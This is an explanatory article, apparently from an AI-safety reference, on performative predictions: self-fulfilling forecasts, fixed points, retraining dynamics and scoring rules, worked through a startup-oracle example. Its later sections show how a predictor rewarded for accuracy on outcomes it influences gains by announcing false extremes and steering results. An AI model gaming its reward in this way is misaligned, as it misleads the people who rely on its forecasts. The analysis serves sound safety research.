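# Predictions with Several Self-Consistent Answers: Safety, Transparency and Human Oversight of Predictive AI

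## What is a self-referential prediction, and how can it have several correct answers?

A self-referential prediction is a forecast that can influence the event it predicts, because people hear it and act on it. Forecasts of elections, prices, traffic and bankruptcies are often of this kind, but forecasts of rain mostly are not, because they do not affect the weather. Economists and sociologists argued about self-referential predictions for much of the twentieth century. The topic has returned in AI safety, where some researchers want to build systems that only answer questions and never act. Such a system still affects the world through its answers. Sometimes several answers would each turn out correct if announced, so whoever picks among them helps determine what happens.

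The classic example is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) imagined a solvent bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their savings, the queues frighten other depositors, and the bank fails within two days. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict. He used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for a belief that starts out false and becomes true through the behaviour it provokes. In a footnote, he mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that makes the prophecy fail. This is now usually called a self-defeating prediction.

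Machine-learning researchers call both "performativity". *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses the term for any causal influence of a prediction on its target. A video service that expects a visitor to like a clip displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that forecasts an empty road sends drivers onto it. A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts because people or systems react to it.

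From here on, "epistemic AI" means an AI system whose job is to report what is true or likely, not to act. Researchers call such a system an oracle when it only answers questions. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses the term differently, for models that represent their own uncertainty, including uncertainty about which probabilities are right. A system that acts in the world could also be epistemic in that second sense.

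In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the Scientist AI, a current proposal for an AI that only reports. They distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do and what actions will cause from being an agent that makes predictions in order to bring something about. This distinction is harder to maintain when predictions are performative, meaning that they affect the outcomes they predict. An honest predictor in their sense also forecasts the effects of its own released answers, and when an answer must account for its own effects, the facts may no longer determine a single correct number.

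### A founder asks about her startup

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. A high probability attracts money and effort, and a low one drives them away.

Write p for the probability that the oracle announces, and g(p) for the probability of success that the startup then has. The rule g is the reaction function. Heitzig's is

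g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(αp + β), with α = −25/12 and β = −25/36.

The formula is invented, not fitted to data. Its last factor makes g rise steadily, from 0.05 when the oracle announces 0 to 0.95 when it announces 1. If the oracle gives no answer at all, the startup succeeds with probability 0.4, and this no-answer probability is the baseline. A few values show how the founder's prospects move:

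| Announced p | Resulting g(p) | The announcement was |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | too low |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | correct |
| 0.4 | 0.308 | too high |
| 0.7 | 0.674 | too high |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | correct |
| 0.85 | 0.855 | too low |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | correct |
| 1 | 0.950 | too high |

The row for 0.4 shows that announcing a correct prediction can make it wrong. Suppose the oracle correctly calculates that the startup has a 0.4 chance if nobody announces a prediction, and then announces 0.4. This discourages investors, some of them leave, and the chance drops to about 0.31.

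A published prediction p is correct only if g(p) = p. Such a value is a fixed point, or self-consistent answer. Subtracting p from both sides gives a product of four factors that must equal zero. Three of the factors give the solutions 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The fourth, αp + β, is zero only at −1/3, which is not a probability, so the founder's question has exactly three self-consistent answers. None of them equals the baseline, so each would have been false if the oracle had kept it private. This makes each one a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's strict sense.

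Checking the oracle's record will not expose any of the three as wrong. If the oracle announces 0.1 to a thousand founders in this position, about a hundred succeed. If it announces 0.9 to the same thousand, about nine hundred do. Merton noticed the same trouble with human prophets, who can cite the course of events as proof that they were right all along. Yet the startup, the market and the investors are identical in the two cases, and only the announcement differs. Heitzig's conclusion is that an oracle which picks one of these numbers has decided something about the founder's future, and that nothing in her question told it how to decide. (Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of values instead.)

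Proper scoring rules, the usual tool for getting honest forecasts, do not obviously help either. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects the best score by reporting their true belief, provided that the forecast does not affect the outcome. One example is the squared error, which penalises a forecast p by (1 − p)² if the event happens and by p² if it does not. In the founder's case, the forecast does affect the outcome.

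The three answers differ in how small errors affect them. If an announcement is slightly off a fixed point, the outcome is off by roughly that error times the slope of g, which is about 0.49 at 0.1, 1.17 at 0.8 and 0.79 at 0.9. Suppose the oracle repeatedly works out the probability that would result from its announcement and announces that instead. Starting from 0.2, it gets 0.153, then 0.127, roughly halving the distance from 0.1 each time. Starting from 0.79, it gets 0.788, then 0.786, and keeps moving further from 0.8. Starting from 0.81, it drifts up towards 0.9.

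So 0.1 and 0.9 are stable fixed points, and 0.8 is unstable. An announcement of exactly 0.8 would still come true, but only for an oracle with perfect knowledge of the investors. For one that works by repeated correction, 0.8 acts as a watershed, and where the process ends depends on which side it starts. (A warning about vocabulary: Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model "performatively stable" if it remains optimal on the data that its own deployment produces. In that usage 0.8 counts as stable as well.)

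### Why a correct public forecast exists at all

It is not obvious that a forecast can be correct if it changes the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in a 1928 thesis, argued that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would set off economic activity that altered the outcome and made the forecast invalid. The philosopher Karl Popper raised a related doubt about prediction in the social sciences. In 1957 he named the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the oracle whose warning helped bring about what it warned of. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) treats the Oedipus effect as Merton's idea under a new name.

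Two papers formally answered such doubts in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which nobody reacts to, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can change the course of events and still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts, which may pull voters towards the leader (the bandwagon effect) or towards the candidate who is behind (the underdog effect). All three concluded that a correct public prediction exists whenever the predicted quantity stays within finite bounds and the reaction function is continuous (has no jumps).

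For a single probability, the proof needs only a graph of the resulting probability g(p) against the announced probability p, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. At p = 0 the curve is on or above the diagonal, because a probability cannot be negative. At p = 1 it is on or below the diagonal, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point g(p) = p. This is the intermediate value theorem applied to g(p) − p. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used a more powerful result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities.

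This argument allows the curve to cross the diagonal more than once. The founder's curve starts 0.05 above the diagonal, drops below it at 0.1, rises above it again at 0.8 and drops back below at 0.9. A curve that starts above the diagonal and ends below it meets it an odd number of times, unless it touches the diagonal somewhere without crossing. Bengio and colleagues likewise allow that several values, or none, may still be correct after the prediction is released.

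Strong enough feedback produces the extra crossings. If the slope of g stays below 1 everywhere, g(p) − p always decreases as p increases, so it can equal zero only once. A smooth curve can therefore have several answers only if there is some stretch where the outcome changes by more than the announcement does. The founder's curve has such a stretch, since raising the announcement from 0.6 to 0.7 raises her chances by about 0.13.

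*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) models a group of "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid a busy road are hermits. When almost everyone in the group is a tracker, expectations fulfil themselves, so a prediction about the group may have several correct answers. The founder's case is a natural example, since investors who put money in because they expect others to do so are also trackers.

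Knowing that a correct prediction exists is also not enough to find it. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed a forecaster who knows the whole reaction function. Palacio-Vera points out that this is a demanding assumption, because the forecaster must know how much the audience will believe the forecast, and each degree of belief gives a different correct answer. An oracle that understood the founder's business perfectly would still solve the wrong equation if it misjudged how much her investors trust oracles.

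### When no number can be right

The pencil argument fails if the curve isn't continuous. Suppose a navigation service announces each morning the chance of a jam on a certain bridge. If it announces less than 0.5, drivers take the bridge and the chance of a jam becomes 0.9. If it announces 0.5 or more, they take another route and the chance falls to 0.1. No announcement is correct, because any number below 0.5 is too low and any number from 0.5 up is too high. The curve jumps from above the diagonal to below it at 0.5 without ever meeting it.

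The jump in the drivers' response rules out a correct announcement here, which self-defeat alone would not do. Suppose the drivers respond gradually instead, so that the chance of a jam falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0.1 as the announced chance rises from 0 to 1. An announcement of 0.5 then comes true, and it is the only one that does, because the actual chance falls as the announced chance rises, so the two can be equal only once. Grunberg (1986) returned to this point in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, decades after the original theorem, writing that in most cases where a public prediction defeats itself, at least one other prediction would have been correct.

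Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, collects objections to the 1954 theorem and thinks jumps are common enough to matter. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values, so it cannot vary continuously. Newspapers round their poll figures. Shops charge $39.99 because they believe demand drops abruptly at $40. Some of these objections are much weaker than others when the forecast is a probability. The ten-voter problem applies to vote shares but not to the chance that a candidate wins, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 even in a tiny town. Rounding causes only a small error where people's reactions are smooth.

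Thresholds in behaviour are the serious case, and their effect depends on whether the reaction function jumps up or down. If a fund invests only when the oracle announces more than 0.6, the founder's reaction function jumps upward at that point. Upward jumps don't prevent a self-consistent answer from existing, because by a theorem of Knaster and Tarski, a reaction function that never falls has a fixed point even if it is discontinuous. Only a downward jump across the diagonal, like the one in the bridge example, can remove the last self-consistent answer.

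Grunberg and Modigliani conceded that nobody can publicly make a correct prediction about people who want the forecast to fail. They compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show first, and they doubted that it mattered in practice. Harel disagrees, and describes wheat growers who hold back grain so that a ministry's supply forecast fails and the ministry raises a controlled price. The story is plausible, though Harel admits that such cases would be hard to verify because firms would hide what they were doing. Harel adds that people may also react in inventive ways. If an engineer is told that an asteroid will strike in a hundred days, they may devise a defence that nobody could have foreseen, and then the forecaster has no known reaction function to solve. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model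 economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) partly gets around the jumps by letting the forecaster randomise. On the bridge, the service could toss a coin each morning and announce either 0.499 or 0.5. Jams would then occur on half of all days, and its forecasts would look accurate to anyone who treated 0.499 and 0.5 as the same. Perdomo proved that randomised predictions which match outcomes in this sense always exist, however abruptly people react, and that a learning algorithm can find them efficiently from the outcomes that follow its own forecasts. But on any given morning the real chance of a jam is either 0.9 or 0.1, and a driver who hears "about a half" cannot tell which. Perdomo also proved the general result that such a forecaster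 can pass every check of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

### Announcements as evidence and as interventions

The definition of g is still ambiguous, because we can interpret "the probability of success, given that the oracle answers 0.9" in two ways. In the evidential version, which statisticians write as P(success | answer = 0.9), we treat the answer as evidence, so the probability also reflects whatever led the oracle to give that answer. In the causal version, we treat the answer as an intervention, as if someone had typed 0.9 into the report from outside, and count only what the announcement causes. Statisticians write this as P(success | do(answer = 0.9)).

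The probability of success given that the oracle answered p can differ from the probability under do(answer = p), even when the announcement has no effect. Suppose half of all startups of a certain type are strong and succeed with probability 0.9, while the other half are weak and succeed with probability 0.1. In the past the oracle saw detailed accounts, and it answered 0.9 for the strong startups and 0.1 for the weak ones. Now a founder tells it only the general type, and nobody will act on the answer. In the oracle's record, startups that received 0.9 succeeded 90% of the time and those that received 0.1 succeeded 10% of the time, so both answers look self-consistent. They look that way only because the oracle is treating its answer as evidence about the startup. Under do(answer = p), the chance of success is 0.5 for every p, so 0.5 is the only fixed point.

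Heitzig notes that the distinction matters only if the predictor models the process that produces its own reports. If someone gives it hypothetical reports and asks what would follow, the two readings agree. The causal reading is safer for an AI system that has a lot of information about its own training, and Heitzig says the Scientist AI design adopts it. This reading removes only the answers that arise from correlation alone. The founder seeking investors still has three self-consistent answers, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, because the announcement does affect investment in her case.

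## Which of the self-consistent answers does a system reach?

A predictor can reach one of several self-consistent answers without anyone having chosen it. Developers routinely retrain a forecasting model when its forecasts drift away from the outcomes. If the forecasts influence the outcomes, each retrained model changes the outcomes that the next one is trained to predict, and the answer this process eventually reaches can depend on the first model's forecasts.

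Suppose the founder's oracle announces the same probability p each year to a large group of founders in her position, and a share g(p) of them succeed. Its developers then refit it to minimise the squared error on that year's outcomes. The single number with the smallest average squared error is the share that succeeded, so next year's announcement is g(p). Here are two oracles that differ only in their first announcement:

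| Year | Oracle starting at 0.40 | Oracle starting at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.850 |
| 1 | 0.308 | 0.855 |
| 2 | 0.227 | 0.859 |
| 3 | 0.170 | 0.864 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.868 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.888 |

The left-hand oracle's predictions are approaching 0.1, and the right-hand oracle's are approaching 0.9. Evidence about the startups can't explain the difference, because the founders, investors and retraining method are the same in both columns. The two sequences start on opposite sides of the watershed at 0.8, and neither can cross it because g is increasing everywhere.

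The developers of the left-hand oracle would probably not notice anything odd. Its forecasts are too high every year, but by less each time, which looks just like an upward bias being corrected. The developers also had a sensible reason to start at 0.40, the success rate in data from before the oracle existed. Heitzig points out that someone who starts honestly from this baseline never reaches the optimistic answers.

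Near 0.8, chance affects the outcome more than the starting point does. With 1,000 founders a year, chance typically moves the observed success rate by about 0.013 in either direction. If an oracle announces 0.79, its forecast drifts down by only about 0.002 a year, so one lucky year can push it above 0.8, where the drift is up towards 0.9.

### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

Developers of neural networks usually adjust a model in small steps by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss changes with each parameter and moves the parameters downhill. For the founder's oracle, the expected squared error of announcing p is

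g(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − g(p))p²,

and the slope of this error with respect to p is

2(p − g(p)) + g′(p)(1 − 2p).

The term 2(p − g(p)) reflects how wrong the forecast was. The term g′(p)(1 − 2p) comes from the forecast's effect on the startup, and a system that followed it would pursue a high score by changing the outcome.

A stop-gradient is an instruction in the training code to treat a quantity as constant when calculating slopes. If the developers apply one to g(p), the influence term disappears. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes also removes it, because the outcomes are fixed data. The remaining term moves the forecast up if it was too low and down if it was too high. The training therefore no longer rewards the oracle for influencing the startup, but the forecast still affects the startup and still settles at 0.1 or 0.9.

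Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found that retraining, this kind of gradient descent and prediction markets all lead to fixed points or close to them. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under their formula 0.6 is unstable, so a newspaper that first prints 0.55 and keeps correcting itself will end up at 0.1, while one that first prints 0.65 will end up at 0.9, a much worse result for the bank.

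### When the starting point stops mattering

If the feedback is weak enough, the system reaches the same answer from every starting point. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved a condition for this in the original *Performative Prediction* paper (2020). They describe a model by a list of numerical parameters θ, and write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises while that model is in use. A performatively stable model has the lowest expected loss of any model on its own D(θ), so retraining on that data returns it unchanged.

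Their condition uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits the model's influence. Moving the parameters by a distance d changes the data distribution by at most εd, measured by the earth mover's distance (the least average distance by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other).
- The smoothness β limits how abruptly the loss responds. The gradient of the loss changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or in the data.
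- The strong convexity γ is a minimum curvature. The loss must curve upwards at least as much as the parabola γθ²/2 does, which gives it a single clear minimum.

The theorem is that if ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single performatively stable model from any starting model. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd, so the gradients differ by at most βεd, and the curvature keeps the two retrained models within βεd/γ of each other. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1 when ε < γ/β, so all starting models converge to the same one.

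For a forecaster that announces one probability and minimises half the squared error, β and γ both equal 1, and ε is the steepest slope of the reaction function. The condition then requires the slope to be below 1 everywhere, which is the same condition that rules out multiple answers. The founder's curve fails it because its slope reaches about 1.33 near p = 0.66.

Retraining can converge even when the condition fails. The founder's oracle converges from every starting point, but the answer it reaches depends on where it starts. On the bridge where drivers switch routes abruptly at 0.5, retraining never converges because no forecast is self-consistent. If the service announces 0.9, jams occur on a tenth of days and it retrains to 0.1. Jams then occur on nine-tenths of days, so it returns to 0.9 and the cycle repeats.

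Retraining can also fail to reach a stable point that does exist. Suppose the drivers respond smoothly but strongly, so that near the self-consistent forecast of 0.5, each rise of 0.01 in the announced chance of a jam lowers the actual chance by 0.015. A forecast of 0.51 then leads to 0.485, then to about 0.52, and each error is 1.5 times as large as the last. If the service instead moves only halfway towards the observed rate each time, 0.51 leads to 0.4975 and the error soon disappears. Smaller corrections would not help the founder, because the forecasts would still move away from 0.8.

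Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also showed that none of their three requirements can be dropped. In one example, the loss is a straight line, with no curvature, so the best parameter is always at one end of its range. Even a tiny influence on the data then makes retraining jump back and forth between the ends, although a stable point lies in the middle.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that the effect of the initial model fades geometrically when the best new prediction is a fixed signal plus a linear function of the old prediction, and that function shrinks its input. The founder's oracle still depends on its starting point because her investors' response is curved, with a steep stretch between two flatter ones.

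All of this assumes that developers observe the outcome of every prediction, but often they observe only some. A bank, for instance, learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on observed outcomes can undermine the convergence guarantee. They propose training against the worst case within a confidence interval for the missing outcomes, which keeps the model within a bounded distance of the true stable point.

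### Stable is not the same as optimal

A performatively stable model need not be performatively optimal. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data it would itself produce. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast.

In their example, a feature X is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θX. The true probability is 0.5 + μX + εθX, where μ is the real effect of the feature and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, θ is 0.25 for the stable model and about 0.33 for the optimal one. When X is +1, the stable model forecasts 0.75, which matches the true probability. The optimal model forecasts about 0.83, but the true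 probability is then about 0.77.

The optimal model is therefore wrong about the coin, yet its expected squared error is lower, at 0.183 against 0.188. It gives up some accuracy in the forecast to make the coin more predictable. Retraining leads to the stable model, because each round takes the data as given. (The two can't be far apart if the influence is weak and the loss is strongly convex and not too steep in the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks in proportion to ε.)

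A stable forecast can still be a poor one. In 2025, Perdomo proved that the randomised forecasts which match outcomes are also performatively stable under squared error, then constructed a case where they have the largest squared error of any forecast. In this case, the chance of an event is 0.01 above the forecast for forecasts up to 0.5, and 0.01 below it for higher ones. A forecaster that randomises between 0.5 and a slightly higher number, much as the bridge service could, has a squared error of about 0.25. Announcing 0 or 1 would reduce it to 0.01.

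### Strong feedback and many predictors

Finding any stable model can be difficult when feedback is strong. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that the problem becomes PPAD-complete just above the threshold of εβ/γ = 1. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The difficulty comes from having many parameters. When the prediction is a single probability and the reaction function is continuous, a computer can find a fixed point by repeatedly halving an interval that must contain one. But this method favours some fixed points over others. In the founder example, it tries 0.5 first, finds that this prediction would lead to a chance of about 0.42, discards everything above 0.5 and closes in on 0.1.

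Randomising avoids the hardness result. Perdomo's 2025 method runs an online algorithm that makes forecasts one at a time and keeps its past errors balanced across every group and forecast level it checks. The finished predictor picks one of the earlier prediction rules at random for each new case. Its errors shrink roughly as 1/√n with n observed outcomes, the usual rate in statistics. However, the theorem does not favour any fixed point over another.

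*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extended this to general models and losses. It shows that if a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, is used to deploy models, then a random choice among all those models is approximately stable, however people respond. This is a strong result about existence and speed, but it uses a lenient standard of stability. For example, an oracle might toss a coin and tell each founder either 0 or 1, when the true chances after those announcements are 0.05 and 0.95 respectively. Neither announcement is correct, but the oracle counts as stable because its squared error is 0.05, while the best single number for the same outcomes, 0.5, would score 0.25.

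Several predictors can also influence each other. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) use a matrix to record how strongly deploying each predictor can change the others when they are retrained. Retraining reaches a unique stable point if the matrix's spectral radius, the long-run factor by which it amplifies a disturbance, is below 1. For two oracles that influence only each other, the product of the two influences must be below 1. One oracle could double every change it receives, and the pair would still settle if the other passed on less than half of each change. Above 1, stability is not guaranteed in general, and Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases where losses keep accumulating for a long time under any retraining rule that relies on local information.

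The starting point also matters when a model learns from its own answers. In self-consistency training, developers reward a model for agreeing with the other answers it gives to the same question. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse* (2026) analyses this mathematically, with an added incentive to keep exploring. Suppose there are ten possible answers, one more likely than the other nine, which are equally likely, and the exploration strength is 0.2. By the paper's formula, if the leading answer starts with less than about 24% of the probability, training ends with all ten equally likely. If it starts with more, its probability grows to about 76%. The reward depends only on agreement, so this happens whether the leading answer is true or false.

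### Does the predictor need to know about itself?

Retraining can lead a predictor to a self-consistent answer even if it has no model of itself and never considers the effect of its own answers. This is true of the left-hand oracle in the table, because its answers influence the outcomes it is retrained on.

Repeated use has the same effect without any retraining. Suppose the founder asks again every month, and each time the oracle's input includes its last published answer and the investors' reaction. If that reaction follows the same curve, the oracle's answers fall as in the left-hand column of the table until she gets the same reply every time. The online essay *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes this process for an imaginary forecasting system called the Predict-O-Matic. The essay adds that two such systems with no self-knowledge could do the same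 if each received the other's predictions.

The objection has more force for a single question put to a fixed model. The essay replies that trust in any predictor is enough. Suppose oracle A has no model of itself but has learned from its data that another oracle, B, is nearly always right, and the founder's investors are about to consult B. A drafts a story in which B announces 0.5. In that story the startup's chance becomes about 0.42, which conflicts with B's record, so A changes B's announcement to 0.42. That lowers the chance again, and the revisions continue down to 0.1. If B had announced 0.85 in the first draft, the revisions would have ended at 0.9.

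This thought experiment depends on how A searches. In the comments, the author conceded that the process might get stuck, because changing B's forecast to fit the story and changing the story to fit B's forecast can work against each other. The author still expected a good search to find fixed points, since they are among the most plausible stories. A could instead use a beam search, which develops many candidate stories at once and discards the implausible ones. In the founder's case, such a search could also keep 0.8, because it tests whether each story is consistent and never adjusts a forecast towards the outcome. The choice between 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would then depend on some other feature of the stories.

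A predictor that does simulate itself may arrive at a fixed point by accident. Its simulation contains a simulation of itself, which contains another, until one of them runs out of computing power and gives no answer. In the essay's example, the founder's chance with no answer is 0.40, so the simulation just above the failed one predicts 0.40. The next one up predicts the founder's chance after an announcement of 0.40, which is 0.31, and those above it predict 0.23, 0.17 and 0.14. If the chain ends there, the real oracle announces 0.14, and the founder's chance is then about 0.12. With more levels, the announcement would get closer to 0.1. The failure at the bottom sets the starting point at the baseline of 0.40, which leads towards the pessimistic answer because it is below 0.8.

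### Ideal predictors that include themselves

Theorists have tried to avoid the endless chain by building the fixed point into the definition of an ideal predictor. The standard ideal, Solomonoff induction, weighs all computable hypotheses about the data and favours simpler ones. This predictor is not computable, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains it.

A reflective oracle, a mathematical device unrelated to question-answering AI, solves this problem. It answers questions about randomised programs that can themselves query the oracle, such as whether a program will output 1 with probability above one half. It must answer correctly if the probability is above or below the threshold, but may answer at random if the two are equal. Random answers resolve the paradox of a program that queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite. The oracle gives each answer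 with equal probability, and the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) uses a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such oracles exist. Kakutani's theorem is related to Brouwer's and covers cases where several responses are allowed. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a newer version of the proof.

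*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes a predictor built this way that belongs to its own class of hypotheses. No other member of the class can beat it by more than a bounded total. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same device for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they observe. If an agent's hypotheses include the true universe with the agent in it, its predictions converge to the truth. Several such agents can then predict one another consistently, without endlessly guessing about each other's guesses.

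These constructions guarantee a consistent answer, but not a unique one. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then output 1 only if the answer is yes. It would be consistent for the program to output 1 always, never, or half the time. Different reflective oracles give different answers, and Kusum's construction begins by fixing one of them.

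## Does rewarding accuracy keep such a predictor honest?

Retraining leads to a self-consistent answer because each round treats the recorded outcomes as fixed. Developers could instead reward a predictor for its score on outcomes that its own forecasts have influenced. A predictor that maximises this reward will usually give a false forecast, even when a true one is available.

Proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only when the forecast does not affect the outcome. If announcing p changes the event's probability to g(p), the forecaster controls both the forecast and the probability it is compared with.

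### Two ways to lower the loss

The squared error of a probability forecast is also called the Brier score. Multiplying out its expected value for the founder's oracle gives g(p) − 2p·g(p) + p², and adding and subtracting g(p)² turns this into

(p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p)).

The first part is the inaccuracy of the forecast, which is zero at a fixed point. The second is the variance of the outcome, which measures how hard the outcome is to predict even for someone who knows its exact probability. It is 0.25 when the chance is one half and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain. In ordinary forecasting the variance is constant, so the only way to lower the loss is to be more accurate. In the founder's case, the announcement changes both parts. These figures are computed from her reaction function:

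| Announced p | Resulting g(p) | Inaccuracy | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.0500 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| 0.4 | 0.308 | 0.0084 | 0.2133 | 0.2217 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.0500 |

The honest answers have expected penalties of 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09, but announcing 0 or 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.05, the lowest of any announcement. Both of these announcements are false once made. A founder who hears that she is certain to fail still has a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding. Compared with the honest answer of 0.1, announcing 0 adds 0.0025 to the expected penalty because the prediction is wrong, but removes 0.0425 because her failure is now easier to predict.

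The two best announcements have exactly the same expected loss. If the oracle announces 0 to a thousand founders, about 50 succeed, and if it announces 1, about 950 do. The reward doesn't distinguish between these results, so something incidental, such as where training started, has to break the tie. An oracle that starts at 0.7 and follows the full slope of this loss downhill ends at 1, whereas retraining from 0.7 would take it to 0.1. The starting point that separates low final announcements from high ones is about 0.56 for the first process and 0.8 for the second.

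The choice of scoring rule can also break the tie. Under the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Announcing 0 or 1 then risks an infinite loss. On the founder's curve, the best announcement under this rule is about 0.975, which gives her a true chance of success of about 0.944. The best pessimistic announcement, about 0.02, has a slightly higher expected loss (0.255 against 0.232). Switching from one standard measure of accuracy to another would therefore lead the oracle to choose the announcement that makes her success likely, although neither measure refers to startups.

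A developer could introduce such a preference by accident. Suppose the oracle receives its Brier score plus one bonus point whenever the startup succeeds. This rule is still proper, because the bonus would not change which forecast is best if forecasts had no influence. But when the forecast can influence the outcome, the bonus rewards the oracle for making the startup succeed.

### When the best report misses the truth

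Oesterheld and colleagues worked out how general this problem is. They assume that the predictor knows how its report changes the outcome (the reaction function) and chooses the report with the highest expected score. They also assume that the people who set the scoring rule do not know this function. A report counts as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the predictor believes after the report is published.

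Their first result is that rewarding accuracy can favor a report that is not self-consistent, even when there is exactly one self-consistent answer. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the true belief is the only best report when forecasts have no influence. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function that has that probability as its only fixed point and a slope below 1 everywhere, but under which some other report scores better. In the previous section's coin example, forecasting about 0.83 scored better than the self-consistent 0.75.

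The size of the error follows from setting the slope of the Brier loss to zero. At any best report strictly between 0 and 1,

p − g(p) = g′(p)(p − ½).

The error is therefore the slope of the reaction function at the report, multiplied by the report's distance from one half. It is zero only if the slope there is zero or the report is exactly one half. If announcements are self-defeating, the slope is negative, and the best report is closer to one half than the true probability is. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a more general result. If a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class, there is zero probability that the best report is a fixed point that gives every outcome a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

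They also bounded the error for other scoring rules. Every proper rule corresponds to a convex curve G(p), the expected score of a forecaster who reports p when p is the truth. The bound is

|p − g(p)| ≤ |g′(p)| · |G′(p)| / G″(p).

Here G′ measures how much the rule rewards a more extreme true chance, and G″ measures how heavily it penalises a small misreport. The bound is at most half the slope of the reaction function for the Brier score, and about 0.22 times the slope for the logarithmic score. If the true chance moves a quarter as far as the announcement, the best report can be wrong by up to 12.5 percentage points under the Brier score and about 5.6 under the logarithmic score. When the steepest slope L is below 1, the distance from the one honest answer is at most the error bound divided by 1 − L. This limit is uninformative when L is close to 1.

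In simulations with two outcomes and straight-line reaction functions, for every slope up to 0.5, some choice of fixed point produces an error as large as the bound allows. With steeper slopes, the largest error shrinks, partly because the report cannot go below 0 or above 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues then generated 1,000 random reactions for forecasts of five outcomes, scored the forecasts with the Brier rule, and obtained results for 948. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared errors across the five probabilities. The average error was 0.10, roughly equivalent to one probability being 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low. A quarter of the cases had errors above 0.138. The error correlated more strongly with how lopsided the honest forecast was (0.41) than with the strength of the predictor's influence (0.31). Random matrices are a poor model of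 how investors or voters react, so these numbers are not a guide to the size of errors in practice, but they do show that the theorem's counterexamples are not rare.

### Scoring rules that come closer to honesty

For a yes-or-no question, the bound suggests reducing the error by choosing a rule whose G′ is small compared with its G″ everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules. If G′(p) is e^(Kp), then G″ is K times as large, and the error is at most the steepest slope divided by K. Whoever sets the rule needs to know only an upper limit on the slope to choose a K that makes the error as small as they like.

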